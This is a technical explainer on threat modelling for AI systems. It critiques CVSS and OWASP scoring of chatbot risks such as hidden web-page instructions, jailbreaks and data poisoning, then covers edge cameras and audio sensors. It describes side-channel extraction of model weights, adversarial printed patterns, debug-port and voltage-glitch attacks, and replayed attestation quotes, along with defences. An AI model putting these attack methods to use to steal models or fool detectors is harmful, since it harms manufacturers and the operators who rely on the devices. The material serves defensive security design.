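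Take an attacker who impersonates a user. Moia and colleagues score this at 6.4 on the shared cloud and 5.0 on the device. They do not print the settings behind their scores for the four systems, although FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include them. One combination that produces 6.4 is an attacker on a network who needs no privileges but does need favourable conditions and some action by the victim, and who causes a high loss of confidentiality and low losses of integrity and availability:

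Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 0.78) = 4.70

The sum is 6.32, which rounds up to 6.4. If the attacker needs physical access to the device, the first weight falls from 0.85 to 0.2 and exploitability drops to 0.38. The impact stays the same, so the score becomes 5.1. The published score is 5.0, so the review's settings must have differed somewhat. The review attributes the drop to the need for physical access, but the same row of its table also allows for malware, which an attacker can install remotely.

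FIRST gives physical attacks a low weight because fewer people can touch a device than can reach it over a network. This makes less sense for a product that any attacker can buy than for a computer in a locked office. Suppose an attacker with physical access needs no privileges, special conditions or help from a user, and completely destroys confidentiality, integrity and availability. The flaw still scores only 6.8, or medium, unless the damage spreads beyond the device's own security scope. A manufacturer that fixed only high and critical flaws would not fix it.

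### The device and the shared cloud compared

Where the table below gives two scores, the review considered two ways of carrying out the attack.

| Risk | Device | Shared cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the user | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Missing or inadequate logs | 3.8 | 5.0, 5.5 |
| Reverse engineering | 5.6, 4.0 | 4.6, 4.8 |
| Privilege escalation through a software flaw | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| User unable to disown an impostor's requests | 5.6 | – |
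| Theft of conversations and documents on the device | 5.3, 6.4 | – |
| Side-channel leak | 1.8 | – |
| Exhausting the device's resources | 4.2 | – |
| Wasting the user's paid tokens | 4.8 | – |
| Impersonating the application | – | 4.6 |
| Impersonating the server | – | 5.1 |
| Malicious insider | – | 6.3 |
| Poisoning through user feedback | – | 5.4 |
| Manipulating fine-tuning or retrieval data | – | 6.0, 6.2 |
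| Model reveals sensitive training data | – | 6.5 |
| Remote code execution | – | 7.1 |
| Service disruption | – | 5.3 |
| Hidden instructions on a web page | – | 5.9 |
| Abuse of shared infrastructure | – | 6.4 |

Reverse engineering appears in both columns. The attacker takes apart the model if it runs on a device, but searches the application for access keys if the model runs in the cloud, because a cloud user has only the application. Moia and colleagues therefore treat reverse engineering of the model itself as a threat only to models on devices. Someone who has the model can query it without limit, build an imitation, and look for attacks that work on every other device running the same model.

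However, the chatbot in their example runs a ready-made model, and they note that people can download such models from public sites. An attacker gains little by stealing weights that are already public. The threat matters much more to a manufacturer that ships its own model.

Some of the other differences come from how the review groups risks. The cloud table has no separate rows for exhausting resources or wasting tokens because it includes both under impersonating the user. A cloud user could also be unable to disown requests made by an impostor with a stolen key, but only the device table lists that risk.

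Ten risks appear only in the cloud column, and about half of them depend more on what the application does than on where it runs. Feedback poisoning requires a feedback feature, remote code execution an application that runs code the model generates, and hidden instructions on a web page internet access. Private data used for fine-tuning or retrieval creates two more risks. A model with the same features on a home computer would face similar threats. The shared cloud itself creates the risks of a malicious insider, an impersonated server and application, disruption that affects other customers, and abuse of shared infrastructure.

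Moia and colleagues conclude that models on external servers face more threats than models on devices, because an attacker needs only an address to attack a server, but needs physical access or malware to attack a device. This is plausible for a device that accepts no outside connections. But the table lengths are not evidence for it, because the two systems differ in too many other ways.

Not every change of score makes sense either. The score for token wasting falls from 6.9 in the general table to 4.8 on the device, but the review says it rises because the attacker no longer needs high privileges. The attacker already needed no privileges in the general table.

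Moia and colleagues concede that CVSS gives a malicious insider the same score on a company's own premises as at a cloud provider, where the provider's staff also have access. The scores therefore leave out a difference that matters when choosing a host.

### Why the OWASP rating often comes out higher

The general table also gives a severity rating for each threat, using a method from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The analyst rates eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9, including the attackers' skill, their motive and the chance of detection. Four more ratings cover impact, measured as the loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. The analyst averages each group, and the result is low if it is below 3, medium from 3 to below 6, and high from 6 up. A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a severity, so that medium likelihood and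 high impact, for example, give high severity.

Moia and colleagues report that OWASP's method gave a higher severity than CVSS in most cases, but in their labels it did so for 17 of the 52 threats. It gave the same severity for 29 and a lower one for 6. But it rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated none critical.

Accountability explains part of the gap. Theft of users' prompts scores 3.1 (low) under CVSS but is rated high under OWASP. The review rates the loss of confidentiality at 6, integrity and availability at 0, and accountability at 9 because nobody could trace the attacker. The average is 3.75, a medium impact, which combines with a high likelihood to give a high severity. Without the accountability rating, the average would be 2 and the severity medium.

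CVSS doesn't measure accountability, so it is poorly suited to scoring repudiation. The review's scores of 3.8 and 5.5 for missing logs can only reflect some other harm that the lack of logs helps to conceal.

OWASP's method treats skilled attackers as more likely to succeed, so an attack that only experts can carry out may earn more points for skill than one that amateurs can manage. The review gives 9 for skill to leakage through a graphics processor and 6 to jailbreaks that disguise a forbidden request. Other factors, such as ease of exploitation, give harder attacks fewer points. OWASP opens its description of the method by acknowledging years of debate about how to weight skill, and points readers to more established methods.

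Small disagreements about scores can also change a risk's label. Poisoning the training data has a likelihood of 6.1 and is a high risk, while poisoning the retrieval database has a likelihood of 5.8 and is a medium risk, though their impact ratings are the same. Two extra points on any one of the eight factors would have made the retrieval database risk high too. OWASP recommends tuning the method until its results match the judgement of a team of experts, which suggests that the numbers mainly help make that judgement consistent.

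### Two low scores for shared hardware

In the general table, Moia and colleagues give a CVSS score of 2.6 to shared-cache inference, in which an attacker learns about other users' prompts from a shared cache, and 3.8 to leakage through a graphics processor. Both scores are low, and a provider might reasonably put these threats near the bottom of its list.

The score for the graphics processor is based on a study of magnetic emissions and assumes an attacker with physical access and administrator privileges. It is therefore of very little use for judging the threat from a tenant who rents time on the same processor remotely.

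The cache score does concern a remote attacker with an ordinary account, but it depends heavily on three assumptions in the review: that the loss of confidentiality is low, that the victim must take some action, and that success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. FIRST allows a high confidentiality rating even for a partial leak if the information could do direct, serious harm, as a patient's medical notes might. That change alone raises the score to 4.8. If the analyst also decides that the victim's normal use of the service doesn't count as an action, the score rises to 5.3. If the attack also works reliably, the score reaches 6.5. Researchers have since measured how well such attacks work, so a provider need not guess at this last setting.

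The cloud table groups shared-cache inference with attacks that flip bits in a model's memory, under abuse of shared infrastructure, and scores the whole group at 6.4. A reader looking up the severity of cache leakage could therefore find two different scores.

### Impact first, then likelihood

OWASP's method starts from the formula that risk equals likelihood times impact. Microsoft rejects this multiplication for services used on a massive scale. A severe but unlikely threat gets a modest score, which creates "false comfort" and pressures teams to dismiss the threat. In OWASP's grid, for instance, high impact with low likelihood gets the same medium rating as low impact with high likelihood.

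Microsoft's objection is much stronger for a large multi-tenant service than for a single locally hosted model, because the service handles far more interactions. In Microsoft's example, a failure occurs once in a million interactions. A service that handles two billion interactions a day would see about 2,000 failures daily, while someone who sends 200 prompts a day to a model at home would wait almost 14 years for one, on average. The objection also applies to edge devices that sell in large numbers, since a million units, each used as often as that home model, would produce about 200 failures a day.

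Multiplication would show the team the problem if they multiplied the harm by the expected number of cases per day instead of the likelihood per interaction. But a scale from low to high, or from 0 to 9, doesn't give them that number.

Microsoft's alternative sets priority by impact and uses likelihood only to shape the response, so it doesn't multiply the two. Every threat still needs a response plan, however unlikely it is.

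The problem is smaller in CVSS, which adds exploitability to impact, but a difficult attack still ranks lower. In the review's general table, extracting memorised training data and leakage through a graphics processor both have an impact of 3.6 but score 5.3 and 3.8 overall. Under Microsoft's rule they would have equal priority, though they might get different responses.

The rule does not produce a complete ranking. Sixteen of the review's 52 threats, most of them jailbreaks, have an impact of 4.7, so a team would need another way to decide which to tackle first. It also does not correct a poor estimate of impact. The review gives shared-cache inference an impact of 1.4, which would keep it near the bottom under either system, but a high confidentiality rating would raise its impact to 3.6. A provider should therefore start by finding out what its tenants put in their prompts. It should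 also record the chosen settings with the score in the threat register, so that someone can rescore the threat when the evidence changes.

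## An edge device in an attacker's hands

Suppose a manufacturer sells warehouses a security camera that alerts staff when someone is on site at night. The camera runs a vision model that distinguishes people from forklifts and foxes. The manufacturer trained the model on its own footage and wants to keep the weights secret, but the camera hangs on an outside wall, where anyone with a ladder can steal it.

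The data flow diagram has three outside parties: whatever is in front of the lens, the warehouse's staff, and the manufacturer's cloud service, which stores video and sends updates. Inside the camera, one process prepares each image and another runs the model. The data stores are the flash storage (which holds the software, the model file, the camera's keys and the Wi-Fi password), the working memory and the event log. On a server, an engineer could merge most of these parts into one box, as Hernan and colleagues suggest, but for the camera it is better to draw the flow between the memory and the chip that runs the model, because someone who opens the casing can measure it. The trust boundary follows the casing, on the assumption that it stays shut.

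*Security threats and risks in Edge AI* (Sędkowski, 2026) uses STRIDE to sort threats from the research literature across three layers: edge devices (such as the camera), the cloud, and the "fog" of computers in between. The threats particular to edge AI include physical access, manipulation of the model and data leakage. The paper recommends authentication, cryptography, monitoring and redundancy. A team turning this list into a design has to decide which attacker each measure should stop.

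### Four kinds of access

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe four attacker profiles: query access, software control (outside any protected region of the chip), device capture and laboratory access. With device capture, the attacker can read the storage, try the debug ports, measure power use or radio emissions, and disturb the chip to cause errors. With laboratory access, the attacker can also strip the packaging from a chip and put probes on its wiring.

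The attacker profiles do not form a strict order of increasing capability. Some attacks that disturb a chip work through software alone, and a thief who holds the camera does not automatically control the code in its protected region. Oesch and colleagues also want every security claim to include the assumed limits on the attacker's queries, measurements, time, equipment and captured devices.

They do not use STRIDE. The table below applies their profiles to the warehouse camera and lists the minimum access each attack needs.

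| Threat | Example | Least access | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An intruder wears a printed pattern that the model takes for background | Query access | Train the model on such patterns; add a motion sensor |
| Spoofing | A thief copies the camera's key and sends false video | Device capture | Give each camera its own key, in protected storage, and revoke it after a theft |
| Tampering | Malicious software installs a model that ignores one particular van | Software control | Run only signed software and models; refuse old versions |
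| Repudiation | An insider deletes an alert and denies having received it | Software control | Send signed log entries off the camera at once |
| Information disclosure | A thief recovers the weights, stored video and Wi-Fi password | Device capture | Encrypt the storage; close debug ports; isolate the model; disguise its computation |
| Information disclosure | A specialist reads a key from the chip's wiring | Laboratory access | Use a chip with tested physical protection |
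| Denial of service | Someone sets off the tamper sensor, and the camera erases its keys | Device capture | Cover the same area with a second camera |
| Elevation of privilege | A thief starts the camera with other software and becomes its administrator | Device capture | Check signatures at start-up; close debug ports |

Several of these defences have limits. A signature shows that the manufacturer approved a model, but the approved model may contain a backdoor. Tamper sensors can also help the attacker (see the denial-of-service row). Oesch and colleagues warn that someone who can trigger a tamper sensor on purpose might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

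### How weights leave a device

The easiest ways to steal the model don't require measuring the chip. Engineers use debug ports to test and program a device, and a port left open may let a thief read the device's memory. The thief can also try to copy the firmware (the software in the camera's permanent storage) and look for the model file there. If a software check blocks this, briefly disturbing the power supply may make the processor carry out the check incorrectly.

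Encrypting the model file helps while the camera is off, but the camera has to decrypt the weights to use them. Developers of phone apps often overlook this. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), researchers recovered encrypted models from apps' memory after the apps had decrypted them. They easily captured 12 of 15 models just before the app released the memory, because the app had not erased it first. The problem affected 347 apps, counting others that used the same models and protection. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the 2020 study also found that 41 per cent of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. Erasing the memory is a good fix for an app that loads a model occasionally, but a camera that watches a yard all night has to keep its weights in memory the whole time.

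If those routes are closed, an attacker can try to work out the weights from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. A layer of a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum:

new sum = old sum + weight × input

When the chip writes a new sum over the old one, it gives off a signal that depends slightly on how many bits change. Suppose the old sum is 4, the input is 3 and the weight is 1, 2 or 3. The new sum is then 7, 10 or 13, so binary 0100 becomes 0111, 1010 or 1101, which changes two, three or two bits respectively. A signal that fits three changes points to a weight of 2. If the signal fits two changes, the attacker can tell weights 1 and 3 apart by repeating the step with an input of 1, which changes one bit if the weight is 1 (4 becomes 5) and two bits if it is 3 (4 becomes 7).

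On a real chip, many other calculations hide this signal. The attacker therefore records thousands or millions of runs with known inputs, predicts the bit changes for every possible value of the weight, and picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the recordings. The attacker then uses that value to calculate the next running sum and moves on to the next weight.

### What experiments have recovered

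*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) tried this on the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers for devices such as cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning the type, size and order of its layers. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered that information from Google's Edge TPU, a chip built to run models on small devices.

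| Attack | Hardware | Recovered | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
| TPUXtract | Edge TPU on a Coral Dev Board | Layer settings of 18 vision models, with 99.91 per cent accuracy; no weights | One for each setting tried |

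The BarraCUDA target was a version of EfficientNet, a real vision architecture with millions of parameters, so the researchers recovered less than 1 per cent of it. On the Jetson Nano, they spent ten days recording and then needed about six minutes of computing per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work. The researchers thought they lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or state could manage it. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which is difficult for a camera on an outside wall.

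Kraken needed far fewer recordings than BarraCUDA because it used more of the signal. Graphics processors run threads in groups of 32. BarraCUDA modelled only one thread at a time, while Kraken added up the predicted bit changes of all the threads in a group that used the same weight. Kraken also chose the inputs so that each result depended on only one weight, which an attacker cannot always do.

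They then tried the attack on a desktop graphics card running a small language model, with an antenna a metre away behind glass. Given the first seven weights in each of three matrices, they looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. They say the attack is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would stop it at a distance.

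TPUXtract tests possible settings for a layer by running them on the chip and comparing the emissions with those of the secret model. This takes about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for a network of 28 layers. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) had earlier distinguished 15 common architectures on a Jetson Nano, whereas TPUXtract also works on previously unseen architectures. The attacker must be able to run other models on the device, so a camera that accepts only signed models would hinder the attack, though an attacker could try to collect the comparison signals from a development board with the same chip.

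It is doubtful that any of this amounts to stealing a working model. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a sceptical reassessment, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) say they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. Three of them also worked on BarraCUDA, whose target had random weights. When they simulated that setting and always gave the attacker the correct earlier values, the attack recovered about 86 per cent of the first layer exactly. With a trained model and an attacker who had to build on earlier guesses, at the same noise level and with 12.24 million recordings, it exactly recovered 33.9 per cent of the first layer and 1.74 per cent of the second.

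Rounding explains part of the difficulty. Around 8, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a sum of 8 gives 8, and the attacker cannot tell the two weights apart. Trained networks also discard detail from layer to layer, so the deeper layers often receive zeros or similar values, which reveal little. Even in a simulation without noise, a network of 8 layers took 5,000 recordings and one of 11 layers took 20,000. For one of 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough, and the computing had already cost more than $5,000.

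This result should only partly reassure a manufacturer. An attacker rarely needs the exact weights, and Qaiss and colleagues found that recovering even a few layers reduces the data needed to train an imitation. It also makes the imitation better for designing inputs that fool the original. They studied floating-point weights, so it remains open whether integer weights are easier to recover. The Edge TPU accepts only 8-bit integer weights, so the reassurance does not extend to a camera built on it.

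A device's emissions may expose its input images as well as its model. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack on the Edge TPU that targets input data, which on such devices can include biometric features and medical images. The threat register should therefore list the model and its inputs separately.

### One camera and the rest of the fleet

If every camera runs the same model, a thief who recovers it from one camera can test printed patterns on it at home until one fools it. The same pattern should then work at every warehouse. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for phone apps, where one compromised device exposes the model and its defences on all the others. An imperfect copy may be enough, since inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task.

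The camera's software and communication protocols are also useful to the attacker. The owner may not notice an attack that makes the fleet's models fail only under particular conditions, so Oesch and colleagues worry about that more than about an attack that takes down the whole fleet.

A STRIDE diagram of one camera is likely to miss this threat, because the information disclosure happens in the stolen camera and the spoofing it makes possible happens elsewhere. An engineer can fix this by adding a second camera and the update service to the diagram, then asking what the two cameras share. What they share can also raise the threat's CVSS score.

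The most important fix is to give each camera its own key, and no camera should hold a key that can sign updates for the others. After a theft, the manufacturer can revoke the stolen camera's key, but it cannot recall the weights. It can also send the remaining cameras test images with known answers and check for errors. This may reveal a crude replacement model, but a careful attacker could recognise the test images and return the correct answers.

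The threat model should also define what a device may keep doing while nobody can verify it, because the response to a suspected compromise can itself cause harm. Disconnecting a warehouse camera by mistake is a nuisance, but grounding a healthy drone in mid-flight could do as much harm as an attack.

### Trusted hardware that holds part of the model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps code and data in a region that the rest of the device cannot read, so malware in the camera's operating system could not simply copy the weights from it. The TEE can also withhold the decryption key until a check confirms that the camera is running approved software.

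Edge devices usually have too little protected memory for a whole model. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) therefore runs selected layers in Arm TrustZone, a TEE found in ordinary edge devices, and the rest outside it. It protects the last layers because they are more likely to reveal whether a particular item was in the training data. This is a sensible way to protect the people in the data, but it does much less to keep a manufacturer's model secret, because the other layers remain in ordinary memory.

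Partial protection is even weaker if the private model began as a public one. Work on TEESlice, a later system, showed that attackers can use the public original against such schemes. TEESlice separates the public and private parts before training and protects the private part. Oesch and colleagues conclude that designers should divide a model by what is secret and what the attacker already knows, rather than by which layers are easiest to protect.

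Leaving part of the model outside the TEE can also save time. TensorShield, which protects only the most revealing parts of a model, ran up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE-based methods, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices. Slalom runs most of the calculation on an ordinary accelerator and checks the results. This catches tampering, but the accelerator still has access to the weights, so Slalom does not prevent information disclosure.

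A TEE also gives no general protection against physical attacks. Two older attacks used the processors' own power-management controls: CLKSCREW broke TrustZone, and Plundervolt broke Intel's SGX. These attacks apply to specific implementations, but a manufacturer that claims its TEE withstands theft should say which physical attacks it has tested.

### Disguising the calculation

Masking addresses the emissions directly by splitting each secret value into random shares. The chip works on the shares separately, so no single measurement reveals the value. In a simple version, a weight of 5 might become 12 and −7 in one run and 3 and 2 in the next. The chip multiplies each share by the input and adds the results, which gives the same answer as multiplying the input by 5.

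Activation functions are hard to compute on separate shares. Many networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If 5 is split into shares of 12 and −7, applying ReLU to each share and adding the results gives 12 instead of 5. The chip needs special circuits to compute ReLU correctly without combining the shares, and it must also protect transfers to and from memory. In one set of masked designs, the area-delay product (chip area multiplied by the time taken) was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unprotected version. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey's assessment that masking is infeasible on the smallest microcontrollers.

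Shuffling the order of the multiplications adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from the chip's emissions. A device maker that buys a finished accelerator may not have either option, because it cannot change how the chip calculates.

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) found a way round this for the Edge TPU. They train several interchangeable versions of every layer and choose among them at random in each run. Ten layers with two versions each give 1,024 combinations. The chip cannot follow an "if" instruction, so for convolutional layers, the main kind in vision models, it computes every version and keeps one result. Model size and running time therefore grow with the number of versions.

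In the most varied configuration, leakage fell below the usual statistical detection threshold for most of the network, though some layers stayed above it. Accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent. This is promising for products already on sale, but passing a statistical test does not show that the defence will stop an attacker who knows about it.

### Rearranging the weights

A network can also hold different weights and still compute the same thing. Take a layer with weights W and biases b, followed by ReLU and then a layer with weights V and biases c. For an input x:

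h = ReLU(Wx + b)

z = Vh + c

Now let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons and D a diagonal matrix that multiplies each by a positive number. Replace the weights and biases as follows:

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

ReLU treats each neuron separately, and doubling a positive input doubles its output, so the new first layer gives h′ = DPh. In the next layer, D⁻¹ cancels D and Pᵀ cancels P:

V′h′ + c = VPᵀD⁻¹DPh + c = Vh + c = z

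Here is an example with two neurons, no biases and the input (2, 1). The rearrangement swaps the neurons, then multiplies one by 2 and the other by 10.

| | Original | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two neurons | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | (6, −2) and (10, 20) |
| Outputs of the two neurons | 4 and 5 | 10 and 40 |
| Weights of the next layer | 4 and 5 | 2.5 and 0.4 |
| Final output | 41 | 41 |

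A camera could do this with new random choices each time it starts, or even for each image. An attacker who combines a million recordings would then be mixing measurements of different weights. Oesch and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 patent application and say that nobody yet knows whether it adds much to masking and shuffling.

Rearranging the weights does not protect against an attacker who copies them from memory, because the rearranged model works as well as the original. It also leaves the model open to the same printed patterns, and to imitation by someone who collects its answers. If the device rearranges the weights only at start-up, the attacker can make many recordings before the next restart.

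Scaling a neuron's weights also keeps their direction, so (6, −2) points the same way as (3, −1). *SoK* describes a defence called ArrowCloak that randomises these directions, because attackers can use similar directions to recover disguised weights. Reordering and scaling alone may therefore be easy to undo if the private model started as a public one.

The method can also break the model. ReLU6, a variant of ReLU that caps outputs at 6, would leave the original example at 41 but reduce the rearranged one to 17.4. Rounding in a quantised model can cause smaller errors. Each rearrangement also changes the weights' hash, so a simple tampering check would raise an alarm every time. The camera would instead have to verify both the approved model and the code that rearranges it.

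### Making a stolen copy less useful

Giving each camera a different model is meant to stop one theft from endangering the fleet. The manufacturer can vary the training data, the architecture or the random starting point, but models with different weights can still share weaknesses. Existing methods for training varied models were designed for groups of models that vote together, and it is not known whether they help when each camera runs only one. Oesch and colleagues propose to test this by extracting some of the models, building attacks from them, and trying those attacks on cameras the attacker has not seen. The benefit probably shrinks with every camera stolen, and the manufacturer has to train, check and update all the variants.

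Hardware locking makes a model work properly only with a secret key inside the device. Researchers later recovered information about the key used in one such scheme, HPNN, from the locked model and its output scores, without reading the key directly. Even a perfect lock would not stop a thief from showing images to a stolen camera and using its outputs to train an imitation model.

A watermark helps the manufacturer prove that a copied model is its own. It can be a pattern in the weights or an unusual response to a secret image. If each camera's model carries a different mark, the manufacturer can also tell which camera the copy came from. In STRIDE terms, watermarking defends against repudiation because it makes the theft harder to deny. A watermark cannot prevent a thief from using the model in private, and it is useful only if it survives further training and comparison with other copies.

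These defences mostly serve the manufacturer. The warehouse operator cares more about whether an intruder can walk past the camera unseen, and researchers have worked less on defending against that. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works about on-device AI. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to fool the model, but the reviewers found no paper on defending against such inputs.

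### When there is no secret to steal

If the camera runs an unmodified public model, theft of the weights is not a threat, and the manufacturer can save the cost of masking. The printed pattern then deserves more attention, because an intruder can download the model and design the pattern without stealing a camera. The stored video, the keys and the Wi-Fi password still need protection.

Many products combine public and private weights. A developer may adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Only the added weights are secret, so they may fit in a TEE too small for the whole model. But Kraken points out that a thief also has far fewer weights to recover. The register should record which weights are private and how many there are.

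### The Verkada breach

In 2021, hackers accessed 150,000 live customer cameras made by Verkada, a security company whose cameras ran AI on the device. They also obtained customers' addresses, audio recordings and Wi-Fi credentials. Oesch and colleagues, citing the US Federal Trade Commission, blame a lack of basic safeguards: unique and complex passwords, encryption of customer data and proper network controls.

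A weak password allows spoofing, poor network controls can lead to elevation of privilege, and unencrypted data makes information disclosure worse. Ordinary STRIDE covers all three threats, none of which is specific to AI, but a team that diagrams only the camera and its chip could miss them.

Neither a TEE around the model nor masked multiplication would have prevented any of these failures. Extracting weights from a Jetson Nano took ten days of recording and yielded a small fraction of one model, while the Verkada hackers got live video from 150,000 cameras. The warehouse camera's manufacturer should first secure the accounts that can open customers' video and limit how many cameras any one account can reach. It can then decide whether its weights are valuable enough to justify a more expensive chip.

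## An audio sensor that must prove its state before it gets its keys

A device that stores its own decryption key can unlock its files for anyone who switches it on. *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (Benlloch-Lopez et al., 2025) describes a design that keeps the key on a server instead. The device, a solar-powered sensor in a weatherproof cabinet, classifies sounds with a model on a small computer and sends the results over a 4G mobile network. Each time it starts, it must use remote attestation to prove to the server what software it is running before the server sends the key that unlocks its disk.

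### Threats in three domains

The design treats the sensor, the 4G link and the server as three separate trust domains, and the threat model applies the six STRIDE categories to each. It also includes an attack tree, a diagram that branches from the attacker's goal into different ways of reaching it. The goal here is to compromise the system, and an attacker can reach it through any one of the main branches, which are attacks on the sensor, on its communications and on the server.

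The table matches some of the threats they list to the countermeasures in their design.

| Domain | Threat | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Spoofing: a cloned device sends false reports | An identity key held in a security chip |
| Sensor | Tampering: someone changes the firmware | Measurement of the start-up software; no disk key if it has changed |
| Sensor | Tampering: an attacker supplies a malicious model | Signed model updates |
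| Sensor | Tampering: someone plays sounds designed to fool the model | None that addresses it directly |
| Sensor | Information disclosure: a thief takes the recordings or the model | Encrypted disk partitions, with the key on the server |
| 4G link | Information disclosure and tampering: someone reads or alters the traffic | An encrypted connection on which both ends present certificates |
| 4G link | Repudiation: a compromised sensor denies sending a report | Signed messages and timestamped logs |
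| 4G link | Denial of service: someone jams the signal | None |
| Server | Elevation of privilege: an intruder becomes an administrator | Limited roles, input checks and regular audits |

The researchers plan to test the model signatures and data checks with hostile sounds. But neither control can detect a hostile sound, because it arrives through the microphone and changes no file. The team would need to test the model itself.

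A signature shows which key signed a record but not what state the machine was in, as *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) points out. Attestation is meant to supply evidence of that state.

### From power-on to an open disk

The security chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and keeps a record of the software that starts. In measured boot, each program computes the hash of the next one before running it, and the TPM combines that hash with the value already in one of its registers:

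new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

If someone changes the bootloader, the register ends up with a different value. Malware that starts later can add to the register but cannot restore the expected value. Measured boot only keeps a record. Secure boot stops altered software from running by refusing to start software without a valid signature.

The sensor's start-up sequence has five steps:

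1. The sensor measures each stage from the boot ROM to the operating system's kernel, and the TPM records the hashes.
2. A program on the sensor opens an encrypted connection to the server and sends a quote, which is a statement of the register values signed by the TPM.
3. The server checks the quote, the sensor's status and location, and the time. If everything is in order, it returns a one-time key.
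4. The kernel loads the key into memory, opens the encrypted partitions and immediately erases its copy of the key.
5. If any check fails, the server sends no key and the partitions stay locked.

Legitimate updates change the hashes too. The operator has to give the server the new expected values before updated sensors restart, or the server will lock them out.

The published steps do not mention a challenge, which is a random number that the server sends and the TPM includes in the signed quote. Without a challenge, malware on the sensor could save a good quote, alter the start-up software and send the old quote after the next restart.

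Sokolov found a similar flaw in Project Veraison, an open-source reference program for checking attestation evidence. Veraison's two TPM schemes never compared the challenge it issued with the number in the quote, although Veraison repeated the challenge in its results as if it had checked it. In a test with an emulated TPM, one scheme accepted an old quote in a new session, then rejected the same quote after Sokolov's fix. Sokolov found the flaw in the other scheme by reading its code. The threat register should therefore name the component that makes this comparison, because a diagram that only shows a challenge would not have revealed this flaw.

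The prototype uses a Raspberry Pi 4, which causes another problem. *Trustworthy Secure and Measured Boot on a Raspberry Pi 4*, by Woltjen, Jakobi and colleagues, reports that the board's official bootloader cannot communicate with a TPM. Outsiders cannot add the feature because the bootloader is closed-source. The paper's workaround uses secure boot to start a second, open-source bootloader called U-Boot, which then measures the kernel and other start-up files. The server has to trust everything that runs before U-Boot, and the board's owner cannot replace a leaked signing key or block an old, vulnerable version of the official bootloader.

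In both designs, the boot measurements stop around when the kernel takes over, so the quote does not cover the sound-classification program or its model. Woltjen and colleagues suggest extending the measurements with a Linux feature that records files as programs use them, but did not implement this extension.

### What the researchers built and what they planned

Benlloch-Lopez and colleagues describe a prototype and provide its wiring diagram, but they report no tests. They leave penetration testing, hostile sounds and performance measurements to future work. Their figures, such as less than 15 per cent extra processor load and less than 10 per cent loss of throughput, are theoretical targets.

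Measurements of another protocol suggest that the delay would be tolerable. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attestation took a Raspberry Pi 4 with a TPM about 0.53 seconds, and the initial set-up took 1.8 seconds. These times are only a rough guide, because the protocol retrieves a secret from the TPM instead of having it sign a quote. They also don't show whether the audio sensor's protections work.

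The prototype has three tamper sensors. A GPS receiver reports the location at start-up and every ten minutes, an accelerometer detects movement, and a light beam inside the case detects when someone opens it. If the device leaves its permitted area, the server withholds the disk key, but this only takes effect at the next restart because a running device has already unlocked its disk.

A thief could therefore carry away the whole cabinet with the battery still running and the disk still unlocked. The accelerometer should trigger an alert, and the device should erase the keys in its memory and shut down if someone opens the case. The planned physical tests need to include this theft as well as attempts to open the cabinet in place.

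### Why Microsoft asks two questions

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, gives a more general pattern for AI that runs on customers' hardware. It recommends checking that both the runtime and the components loaded into it can be trusted before releasing model weights, keys or data. Attestation checks the runtime, which is the machine and the software that runs the model. Checking the components, including the model and any documents it consults, calls for provenance, which is verifiable evidence of where a file came from and how it was built.

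An attacker could train a model to ignore breaking glass and persuade an employee to sign it. The model's signature would be valid, and attestation would succeed because the audio sensor's start-up software is unchanged. A provenance check could still reject the model because it did not come from the approved training system.

Suppose the model is genuine but someone has altered the kernel so that it copies the microphone's recordings and changes "breaking glass" to "traffic" in every report. The model would still pass its provenance check, but attestation should reveal the altered kernel.

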